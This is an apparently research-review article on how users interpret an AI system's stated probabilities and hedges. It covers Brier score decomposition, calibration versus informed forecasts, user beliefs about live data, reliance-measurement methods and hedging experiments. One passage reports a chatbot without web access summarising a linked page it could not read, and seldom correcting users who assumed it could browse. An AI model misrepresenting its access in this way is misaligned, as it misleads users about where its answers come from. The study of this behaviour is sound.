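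The survey measured how people use 50% themselves, not how they interpret it when someone else uses it. But a person who uses it to mean "no idea" could easily read an AI system's "50%" the same way. People who assign 50% to "possible" because it is the midpoint may be doing something similar.

This misunderstanding matters most when the event is rare. Suppose it rains in Lisbon on 5% of July days. A 50% forecast for a July day means that rain is ten times as likely as usual, which is a good reason to take an umbrella. A reader who thinks 50% means "no idea" will assume the usual 5% and leave the umbrella at home.

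The opposite mistake, using 50% to mean "I don't know", is just as serious. If an event happens on 5% of July days, a model that knows only the month should give 5%, not 50%. Writing 5% every day would give an expected Brier score of 0.0475, while writing 50% would give 0.25 (lower is better). If a football match can end in a draw, 50% isn't a neutral answer about whether a team will win, because winning is one of three possible results. Saying "I don't know" would avoid the confusion. A bare "50%" also doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

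### Does naming the reference class help?

As a simple remedy, Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed adding an explanation to the forecast. In their wording, the 30% means that at least a trace of rain follows in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction. It does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. They did not test whether the explanation worked.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2016) reports two studies with 1,337 people in the UK and the US. Naming the reference class helped people understand the forecast only when the forecast also specified the area. Replacing the percentage with words did not help. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, the same researchers describe the gains from such changes, including their own, as slight at best.

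Similar misunderstandings occur in medicine. Gigerenzer and Galesic's *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* describes a psychiatrist who told patients that an antidepressant carried a "30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem". Many thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. After the psychiatrist began saying instead that three to five of every 10 patients on the drug report such a problem, patients became less anxious about taking it.

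Gigerenzer and Galesic then asked 190 people in Berlin what the original sentence meant. Among those aged 18 to 35, 78% of people with good number skills and 65% of those with weaker skills understood that it referred to a share of patients. Among those aged 60 to 77, the figures were 38% and 33%, and another third thought it referred to sexual encounters. Good number skills therefore helped little, especially among older people. Gigerenzer and Galesic consider naming the reference class necessary but not sufficient, because some patients misunderstand a risk even when the class is named.

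The psychiatrist's new sentence replaced the percentage with a count and specified that the count was of patients. Specifying patients probably matters more, because "a 3 in 10 chance of rain" is as unclear about its reference class as "a 30% chance". Mylne found that studies have produced conflicting results on whether people do better with percentages or counts.

An AI system could name a reference class for the match by writing "Teams with this record win about 70% of their home games". A reader could check that against past results, and the wording makes clear that the number does not come from a match report. But the sentence is only useful if the figure comes from a real count, as when a weather service counts how many of the days for which it forecast 30% were wet. Otherwise, the reference class would only make a language model's guess look like a statistic.

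## How a calibrated guess differs from an informed forecast

A good calibration record doesn't show that a system has looked anything up. Suppose it rains in Lisbon on 30% of days at a certain time of year. An assistant without live data could learn this from its training text and answer "30%" every day. An assistant with live data could read the weather forecast and answer 90% on some days and 10% on others. Both can be perfectly calibrated, though only the second uses information about the particular day. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

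### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does show the difference. Suppose the informed assistant says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 30% of days overall. The informed assistant's Brier score is 0.09, while an assistant that always says 30% scores 0.21.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed where such a gap comes from in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the score into three terms. To derive them, group the days by stated probability. In group *k*, the assistant says $p_k$ and it rains on a share $o_k$ of days, so the average squared difference is

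$$o_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-o_k)p_k^2=(p_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error, and the second is the error that remains even with perfect calibration. Averaged over all days, the second term equals $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ minus the variance of the $o_k$, where $\bar{o}$ is the overall share of rainy days. If $w_k$ is the share of days in group *k*, the whole score is

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

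Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. The table adds a third assistant, which uses the same weather forecast as the second but gives underconfident probabilities.

| Assistant | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
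| No live data, always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Live data, says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Live data, says 60% or 40% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The timid assistant is badly calibrated but still scores better than the calibrated guess, and its fault is easier to correct. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Anyone with a record of the timid assistant's forecasts could relabel 60% as 90% and 40% as 10%, which would lower its score to 0.09. Relabelling cannot make the calibrated guess distinguish one day from another, because the guess is 30% every day.

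Live data can help even more with a question about last night's match. If a team wins 70% of its matches, an assistant that always says 70% also scores 0.21, while one that looks up each result can say 0% or 100% and score 0.

Forecasts of real events show the same pattern. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,614 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the betting market Polymarket, all about events after the models' cutoffs. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities, the same probabilities after a standard statistical correction, and the average forecast of the sites' users.

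| Forecast | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.723 | 0.146 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, corrected | 0.034 | 0.723 | 0.129 |
| Human crowd | 0.055 | 0.958 | 0.061 |

After the correction, the model was better calibrated than the crowd, but its Brier score was more than twice as high. The crowd probably did better partly because people could follow the news after the model's training ended.

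A user who sees only one reply cannmake any of these comparisons, since "30%" could come from either kind of assistant. A user who knew that the assistant was calibrated could learn more from a "90%", because a calibrated assistant with no information about the particular day can only repeat the overall rate. But the user cannot tell from one reply whether an assistant is calibrated.

### What the extra information is worth

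Suppose someone holds an outdoor event every day. A tent costs 20 to hire, and rain without a tent causes a loss of 100. The tent is worth hiring whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, because the expected loss without it is then more than 20.

With a constant forecast of 30%, the organiser hires the tent every day and pays 20. With the informed forecasts, the organiser hires it only on the quarter of days with a 90% chance of rain, at an average cost of 5 a day. On the other days, the 10% chance of rain adds an average loss of 7.50. The total is 12.50 a day, so live data saves 7.50. (Perfect foresight would bring the cost down to 6.)

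The saving depends on the price of the tent.

| Price of the tent | Average daily cost with a constant 30% | Average daily cost with 90% or 10% | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.50 | 7.50 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 30 | 22.50 | 7.50 |
| 95 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the tent costs 5, it is worth hiring even on days with a 10% chance of rain, and if it costs 95, it isn't worth hiring even on days with a 90% chance. The better forecast never changes this organiser's decision at either price, so it is worth nothing to them. A guess is good enough for anyone who would do the same thing whatever a lookup showed.

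### How firmly a probability is held

Two assistants can also give the same 30% but differ in how much new evidence would change it. Suppose one relies on a record of 10 similar days, 3 of them wet, and the other on a record of 100, 30 of them wet. Statisticians can describe the two cases with Beta distributions, which spread belief over the possible values of the true rate of rain. In the simplest version, the first number in Beta(*a*, *b*) counts wet days and the second counts dry ones. The mean is

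$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

and each new wet day adds 1 to *a*.

| | Beta(3, 7) | Beta(30, 70) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 30% | 30% |
| Standard deviation | 14 points | 5 points |
| Mean after one more wet day | 36% | 31% |
| Mean after one more dry day | 27% | 30% |
| Dry days in a row needed to bring the mean below 20% | 6 | 51 |

The difference doesn't matter for a single decision about tomorrow. The organiser who can hire a tent for 20 should do so in both cases, because the expected loss depends only on the mean probability. How firmly the 30% is held matters when the user can wait or gather more evidence, since a loosely held estimate could soon fall below the 20% at which the tent stops being worthwhile.

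It is hard to train a model to report firmness because each event happens only once. Dai and colleagues give the example of Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), which both have a mean of 60% and so receive the same penalty in training, whatever happens. A single outcome therefore cannot show which is right.

To get around this, Dai and colleagues also trained on human forecasts. They built a calibrator, a small language model that takes a question and another model's probability and returns a blend of five Beta distributions. The mean of the blend is the corrected forecast, and its spread is the uncertainty about that forecast. On Metaculus questions, they trained the calibrator to match how much individual forecasters disagreed. Polymarket offers only a market price, so for its questions they used how much the price moved over time.

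The calibrator lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Forecasts with a wider spread tended to have larger errors, whereas the models' own confidence ratings were not consistently related to error. The spread is roughly a prediction of how much people would disagree about the question, not a measure of the original model's uncertainty, which the calibrator cannot access. The study excluded sports and weather questions, so the results may not apply to those topics.

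A probability can still be a guess even when more evidence of the same kind would hardly change it. An assistant that has learned from 10,000 days of Lisbon weather would hardly change its 30% chance of rain after one more wet day, but reading tomorrow's weather forecast would move it to 90% or 10%. Murphy's resolution term measures the effect of reading the forecast as the variance of the informed probabilities around 30%. Its square root is 0.35, so a lookup typically moves the estimate by about 35 points. An assistant without live data could warn users by writing "It rains on about 30% of days at this time of year, but today's forecast could change that a lot."

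### Evidence quality as a separate message

A rain warning can express uncertainty about the rain and about the evidence behind the forecast. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) calls uncertainty about the fact itself "direct" and uncertainty about the quality of the underlying knowledge "indirect". In a criminal trial, the strength of a DNA match conveys direct uncertainty about whether the suspect is guilty. A lawyer who asks whether the sample was contaminated is raising indirect uncertainty.

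The spread of a Beta distribution still counts as direct, because it describes what the rate of rain might be. The statement "I have no live results, and I'm going by last season's table" is indirect, because it shows how the assistant arrived at its 70% and what kind of evidence could replace it.

Leaving out the indirect message can have serious consequences. In 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that helped make the case for war. Intelligence officials had warned that the evidence for some of their judgements was limited. A later inquiry, the Butler Review, found that the dossier's failure to make those warnings clear enough was a serious weakness.

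Readers can also confuse the probability of an event with the quality of the evidence for it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it considers the evidence for each equally strong, not because they are equally dangerous. Van der Bles and colleagues report that the scale has caused considerable public confusion. A label such as "high confidence" on an AI answer could cause the same problem, because it could mean either that the event is likely or that the evidence is good.

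### How readers respond to each message

Experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this for direct uncertainty in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short news-style texts that expressed uncertainty about a figure in words or as a numerical range. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, numerical uncertainty made people less confident in the figure but did not make them lose trust in its source. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

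*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that tested messages about evidence quality with 6,489 people in the UK. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive would die (8 in 100 in the first experiment). Some also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence. Everyone then rated how trustworthy the figure was and how far they and the government should base decisions on it.

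The table shows, in standard deviations, how some of these sentences changed the ratings compared with no sentence. Differences of 0.2 to 0.3 are usually considered small.

| Experiment | Description of the evidence | Trust in the figure | Intended use | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Uncertain, for lack of data | −0.28 | −0.19 | Both |
| 2 | Could be high or low quality | −0.36 | −0.33 | Both |
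| 2 | Fairly certain, with a lot of data | +0.13 | 0.00 | Neither |
| 3 | Low quality | −0.31 | −0.28 | Both |
| 3 | Low quality, for lack of data | −0.23 | −0.21 | Neither |
| 3 | Could be high or low quality | −0.22 | −0.29 | Use only |
| 3 | High quality | +0.16 | 0.00 | Neither |

Telling people that the evidence was low quality lowered their trust and intended use, and telling them its quality was unknown had about the same effect. People who were told nothing about the evidence responded much like people who were told it was good. If readers of AI answers do the same, they will give a bare "70%" more credit than a guess deserves.

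The "lack of data" sentence is the closest to an assistant's statement that it has no live data. Its effect was significant in the first experiment but not in the third, which had about 300 people in each group instead of about 650. The two estimates are similar, so the smaller groups may explain why the third result was not significant. But participants rated a public health statistic, so the results do not show whether someone who reads "I have no live results" would check the score.

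### What users think a chatbot has looked up

*How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a Searchlight Institute survey that asked Americans what an AI system does when it answers a question. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it followed a script. A database doesn't necessarily contain today's information, so the survey doesn't establish how many people expect live data.

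In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), researchers asked 19 users, most of whom used ChatGPT, to draw and explain how a chatbot produces its answers. Eight described a "super searcher", often one that runs a live keyword search of the internet or a database and combines the results. Six, all with technical backgrounds, understood that a trained model generates the answer word by word. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), researchers found that women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often assumed that the system searched databases or rephrased online sources.

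Whether people are wrong to believe that a chatbot can see certain information depends on the product. *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (Capra and Arguello, 2023) describes a study in which 10 students used a page with web search results on one side and a chatbot on the other. The chatbot could not read the search results, but several students thought it was summarising them. The layout may have encouraged this belief.

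In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people as they used Microsoft's Copilot, which searches the web. The most common belief was again that the system ran a search and summarised the results, which was roughly right in this case. People seem to picture much the same process whether or not the system has live data.

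Participants trusted Copilot more when it linked to sources, though they usually didn't open the links. One participant who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme opened a link and found a page about "Sage and Thyme", a training course on talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but began to have doubts. A link can therefore lead people to think a system has checked a fact even when the linked page is unrelated to it.

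In chat logs, some users act as if a chatbot has internet access when it doesn't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, recorded in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot had no web access or other tools, but in 221 conversations (about 2%), users treated it as if it could read online material, for example by giving it a link and asking it to learn from the page. The share of users who believed it had web access may be higher or lower, because most programming questions don't show whether the user expects the chatbot to look anything up, and some users may have been testing what it could do.

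The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. A text search found an explicit statement such as "I don't have access" in only 25.3% of the 221 conversations, although this method misses subtler corrections. In one conversation, the chatbot listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. A user who believes the chatbot can read the web would take such a reply as confirmation.

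These surveys, interviews and logs do not show whether telling people what an assistant could access changes how they use its probability. Testing this would require an experiment in which everyone reads the same "70% chance that they won", but only some are told that the assistant had live results.

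## How experiments measure the effect of an uncertainty statement

Someone who reads "There is a 70% chance that they won" may come to believe that the team won, revise an earlier guess, look up the score or trust the assistant a little more. These reactions do not always occur together, so two experiments on the same sentence can produce different results only because they measured different reactions.

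| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask how likely the answer is to be right | What the reader believes after seeing the number | Whether the reader would act on that belief |
| Count agreement with right and wrong answers | How often people end up with the AI's errors | Whether they followed the AI or already agreed with it |
| Count checks | Whether the statement sends people to better evidence | What the people who don't check believe |
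| Use a trust scale | The reader's attitude to the system | What the reader does with a particular answer |
| Reveal outcomes partway | How experience changes later responses | How people would read the statement without that experience |

Asking participants how likely they think an event is differs from asking them to translate probability words into numbers, because a reader can know what "70%" means and still believe the chance is 50%. It also gives researchers more information than a yes-or-no question, since people who believe 55% and people who believe 95% will all answer "yes". *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) recommends paying participants by a rule that rewards them for reporting what they actually believe, such as the Brier score.

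Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. A user may trust an assistant and still check its answer because checking takes five seconds, or distrust it and use the answer because there is no time to check. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which people's trust ratings did not match their actions.

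In Love and colleagues' experiment, 89 participants estimated how much of a display was blue or orange, received a machine's estimate and answered again. The true proportion appeared after every trial, so participants could learn how accurate the machine was. In a study of wording, such feedback soon mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the machine's track record. Even when a system's 70% predictions are perfectly calibrated, the predicted outcome doesn't occur three times in ten, so some participants will think a faultless system was wrong at the first reveal. Researchers can avoid both problems by collecting the main answers before showing any outcomes.

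### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Researchers usually define over-reliance as following a wrong AI answer and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people should rely on AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

Agreement with an AI's answer doesn't show that the answer influenced someone. A fan who already thought the team had won, for example, will agree with an AI that says so without relying on it. Most of the reviewed experiments therefore used a judge-advisor procedure, in which the participant answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Researchers can then exclude the cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start. They count how often people who were wrong switched to a correct AI answer, and how often people who were right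 kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

A deeper problem is that these measures judge a decision by its outcome. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can produce contradictory diagnoses. Suppose a participant and an AI disagree about 100 finished matches. The AI is right about 70 and the participant about 30, and nothing indicates which are which. The participant follows the AI in 80 randomly chosen cases.

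| | AI right (70) | AI wrong (30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant follows the AI | 56 | 24 |
| Participant keeps their own answer | 14 | 6 |

The participant is right 62 times (56 + 6) but would have been right 70 times by always following the AI, so the participant relied on it too little. By the usual definitions, however, the main fault is over-reliance, which caused 24 errors compared with 14 from under-reliance.

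Guo and colleagues compare how often a person follows the AI with how often a rational decision-maker would, given the same information. They also separate the loss from following it too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. The size of the loss matters too, because a large deviation from the rational level of reliance can cause no loss. For example, if the AI and the user are both guessing at random about last night's match, every level of reliance does equally well.

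Hullman and colleagues note that taking an umbrella on a day that stays dry is not a mistake if the forecast justified it. To call a decision flawed, researchers must tell participants what their options are, how they will be scored, and enough about the evidence to work out the best choice. Of 39 studies that reported flawed decisions with AI help, only 10 gave participants this information in at least one condition. A bare "70% confident" may not tell participants enough, because they cannot tell what the 70% is based on.

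### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. If *A* is the first estimate, *R* the advice and *B* the final estimate, the weight of advice is

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{B-A}{R-A}$$

Suppose a user puts the chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow at 40%, the assistant says 80%, and the user settles on 60%. The weight the user gives the assistant's estimate is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40% would give 0, and adopting 80% would give 1.

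*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it was low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good.

An average weight may not describe how anyone actually used the advice. Love and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%, which gives an average weight of 0.3 even though the person never compromised. An earlier study they describe found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, so the whole distribution is worth examining. In Love and colleagues' own data, though, simple averaging described most participants best.

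The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, which happened in 2.33% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking in schizophrenia. Its value exceeds 1 when someone moves past the advice. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, this happens in about 6% of cases, and researchers commonly cap the value at 1. When the advice is close to the first estimate, even a small change produces a large weight. If the user first says 68% and the assistant says 70%, a change of one point counts as a weight of 0.5.

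How researchers handle these cases can change the conclusion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with two AI advisors and calculates the weights in two ways.

| Calculation | "Enterprise AI" | "Personal AI" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One weight fitted to all rounds, so that large gaps count more | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average per participant, without gaps under five units and with weights limited to 0–1 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

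The enterprise AI ranks higher on one calculation and slightly lower on the other. The margins of error for the fitted weights overlap widely, so neither ranking is reliable.

### When the right weight is near zero

A higher weight isn't always better, even when the advice is calibrated. Suppose a team wins 70% of its home matches. A fan knows this, and also knows that the top scorer missed last night's game. Suppose such an absence is 3/7 as common among the team's wins as among its other results. The fan multiplies the odds from the record by that ratio:

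$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{3}{7}=1$$

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. The fan now asks an assistant without live data, which answers "70%" based on the same home record. The fan has already used all the evidence for that number, so the best final estimate is still 50% and the right weight is 0. Moving to 60% would count the home record twice. If the assistant had seen the final score, the right weight would be 1.

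In practice the weight may be slightly above zero, for example because the assistant knows a longer record than the fan does. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes the same double-counting when statisticians combine several people's forecasts. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight given to a forecast applies to both the shared and the private information in it. A fan who sees only "70%" can't tell how much of that information they already have, so they can't work out the right weight.

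Someone can give the number a low weight without understanding this, because people generally give too little weight to advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists possible reasons, including that people stick too closely to their first estimate and that they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. A fan who ignored the 70% out of stubbornness would be right by accident. To detect understanding, researchers must check whether the weight changes when they tell people what the number is based on.

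### How design choices create or hide effects

Researchers can script an AI's replies so that everyone sees the same answer and only the uncertainty statement changes. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a scripted agent called Marvin and asked about capital cities that participants were unlikely to know, so they had to rely mostly on the wording. This makes an effect of wording easier to detect, and probably larger than it would be among people who know the subject. Live answers from a model are more realistic, but the model may hedge more on hard questions. People might then check hedged answers more often because the questions are hard, rather than because of the hedging. Scripts also let researchers set how often the system is wrong, which affects any score based on right and wrong answers.

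The other statements in an experiment can change how participants respond to an uncertainty statement. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had the same people answer trivia questions with two systems. One mixed moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's…" with very confident ones, and the other mixed the same phrases with doubtful ones. Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident system and 57.4% with the doubtful one. Someone who asks a chatbot one question has no other statements to compare with the answer. Showing each participant a single statement avoids the problem, but it requires many more participants because people differ so much in how they read these phrases.

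In Zhou and colleagues' game, participants saw only the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look it up later. Relying on a right answer gained points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used the same choice, with the option "I'll look it up myself later." Nobody in either study had to look anything up, and participants in Zhou and colleagues' study knew that the points did not affect their pay. Promising to check takes no effort, so these choices may overstate how often people really check. Paying for accuracy makes the choice matter, but it can also make people check more carefully than they would at home. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, relying is the better choice whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Someone whose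 belief in the answer fell from 95% to 55% should therefore still rely on it, and counting choices could miss the change entirely.

**When and how participants see the advice.** Researchers need a first estimate to calculate the weight of advice, but asking for one also makes people think about the question before they read the reply. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only when it contradicted the participant. Participants learned this, so they knew the model disagreed as soon as advice appeared. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted before they could continue. Such a check removes careless answers, but in a study of disclaimers it could hide the main problem, which is that people skim past them.

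Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience. This is less of a drawback for questions about rain and football than for questions about medical diagnosis.

### What conversation logs add and miss

Chatbot conversations rarely follow the sequence of estimate, advice and final answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a user may accept an argument but reject its recommendation, or be influenced gradually over many turns. They suggest also recording source clicks and follow-up questions.

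Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for such follow-up questions in real conversations. They paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message, using publicly shared conversations and ChatGPT logs from volunteers. A language model sorted the messages into "checking" (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), "challenging" (disputing the answer or offering a correction) and "accepting" (carrying on without doing either). In 368,644 cases the user was responding to a verifiable claim or recommendation, and users checked or challenged it in 28.7% of those cases.

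Uncertainty wording made little difference. After adjustment for topic, model, answer length and other factors, answers with such wording had a 10% higher ratio of checks to acceptances and a 4% higher ratio of challenges to acceptances. A 10% increase would turn 10 checks per 100 acceptances into 11. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, uncertainty wording was associated with more checking (8%) but less challenging (14%). Combining the two into a single measure of scepticism would have hidden this difference.

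Unlike experiments, logs record people asking their own questions, with their own reasons to care about the answer. But they miss much of the relevant behaviour. Biswas and Lin could not see source clicks or visits to other websites. They would have counted a person as accepting the answer if that person read "they probably won", opened a sports site and then asked about the next fixture. They would have missed anyone who closed the chat to look up the score, because the study included only people who sent another message. They also counted "Are you sure?" as checking, although asking the same model again cannot reveal a result it cannot access.

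The associations may not be causal, since harder questions may lead to more uncertain answers. The labels are also imperfect. One reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed. The software that detected uncertainty wording was right in about 72% of roughly 20 flagged answers. If such errors were unrelated to users' behaviour, they would make a real effect look smaller.

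### A design for the central question

None of these methods alone shows whether people mistake a guess for a looked-up fact. An experiment could test this by giving the same 70% for an open and a settled event and changing only what the assistant mentions about its access. The two running examples differ in topic as well as timing, so it is better to use football for both. (A second version could ask about rain in Lisbon yesterday and tomorrow.)

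| Access | Last night's match | Tomorrow's match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked live data | "I checked live data. There is a 70% chance that they won." | "I checked live data. There is a 70% chance that they will win." |
| No live data | "I have no live data. There is a 70% chance that they won." | "I have no live data. There is a 70% chance that they will win." |
| No mention | "There is a 70% chance that they won." | "There is a 70% chance that they will win." |

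Each participant would see one scripted reply, in five steps:

1. Participants learn that the team won 14 of its last 20 home matches and that its top scorer is injured, and estimate the chance of a win.
2. They read the assistant's reply and estimate again, which gives both the perceived chance and the weight of advice.
3. They receive a surprise offer to search live sources for 10 cents and revise their estimate.
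4. They state what information they think the assistant had.
5. They fill in a trust scale.

The questions about access and trust come last because asking them earlier could prompt people to search.

Participants would earn €1 minus the squared error of their last estimate, in euros. Someone who believes 70% expects to lose 21 cents. A search that finds last night's score removes that loss, so it is worth 21 cents. For tomorrow's match, a search that moves the estimate to 90% or 10% cuts the expected loss to 9 cents, so it is worth 12 cents. Both searches are worth more than their price of 10 cents. But a participant who thinks the assistant has already searched the same sources will expect to learn little and should not pay for the search.

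The main comparison is between "no mention" and "no live data" for last night's match. In both cases the 70% comes only from the home record. If fewer people search when the reply doesn't mention access, and they give the number more weight, they are probably crediting the assistant with information it lacks. The "checked live data" group shows how people behave when they have been told that it looked. Suppose 30% of that group search, compared with 70% of the "no live data" group and 40% of the "no mention" group. The last group's behaviour is then three quarters of the way from "no live data" to "checked":

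$$\frac{70-40}{70-30}=0.75$$

Repeating the comparison for tomorrow's match would show whether readers make this mistake only about events that are already settled. Asking readers only for the perceived chance could fail to detect the mistake, because a reader can reasonably believe 70% whether the number is a calibrated guess or an informed forecast.

Several confounds could produce the same pattern:

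- An assistant that had really checked a finished match would normally know the result, so "I checked live data" followed by 70% sounds odd. Participants may suspect conflicting reports or a faulty search. The main comparison avoids this reply, but the 0.75 depends on it.
- "I have no live data" may prompt a search merely by reminding people that live data exist. An extra group could read "Live data are available online" before the 70%, which gives the reminder without describing the assistant's access.
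- Participants may already know the result or look it up on their phones, much as outcomes can leak into tests of forecasters. Matches from a minor league, with the team names removed, would reduce this risk.
- Many real assistants do search the web, so people who assume access may be making a sensible guess. The experiment could show that they are wrong about this assistant, but not that they are irrational.

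The experiment would also need about 385 people per reply, or 2,300 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference if 40% of people search after one reply and 50% after another. It would need about twice as many to test whether that difference is 10 percentage points larger for last night's match than for tomorrow's.

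## What users do with an AI system's stated uncertainty

Most experiments on how people respond to an AI system's uncertainty use questions with known answers, such as capital cities or drug doses, so that researchers can count how often people accept a wrong answer. None of the experiments below asked about information the AI could not access, such as tomorrow's rain or last night's match. Their results still apply to such questions, though some apply better than others.

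### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments on hedges, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. Participants could also open its links or search the web.

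For two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was right. A third group saw the answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
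| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| "It's not clear" on half the answers | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

When the AI said "I'm not sure", people agreed with it significantly less and answered more accurately, mostly on questions that the AI got wrong. But people who saw a wrong AI answer still did much worse than people who saw no AI answer.

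The impersonal hedge, "It's not clear," had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better, because neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly when Kim and colleagues compared the two hedges directly. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group reverses the order, with "It's not clear" lowering agreement by 14 points and "I'm not sure" by only 6. The personal hedge may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the "I'm not sure" group were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the other two groups that saw AI answers. People in the "I'm not sure" group were also less willing to use the system in future.

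Random hedges improved accuracy here only because the AI was wrong so often. Compared with an unhedged answer, "It's not clear" lowered participants' accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right on a share *a* of questions, hedging an answer at random therefore changes accuracy by

$$-11.7a+15.2(1-a)$$

Hedges placed at random improve users' accuracy only while the AI's own accuracy is below about 57%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, each random hedge would lower a user's chance of answering correctly by 9 percentage points. Hedges from such a system have to appear mainly on wrong answers to help.

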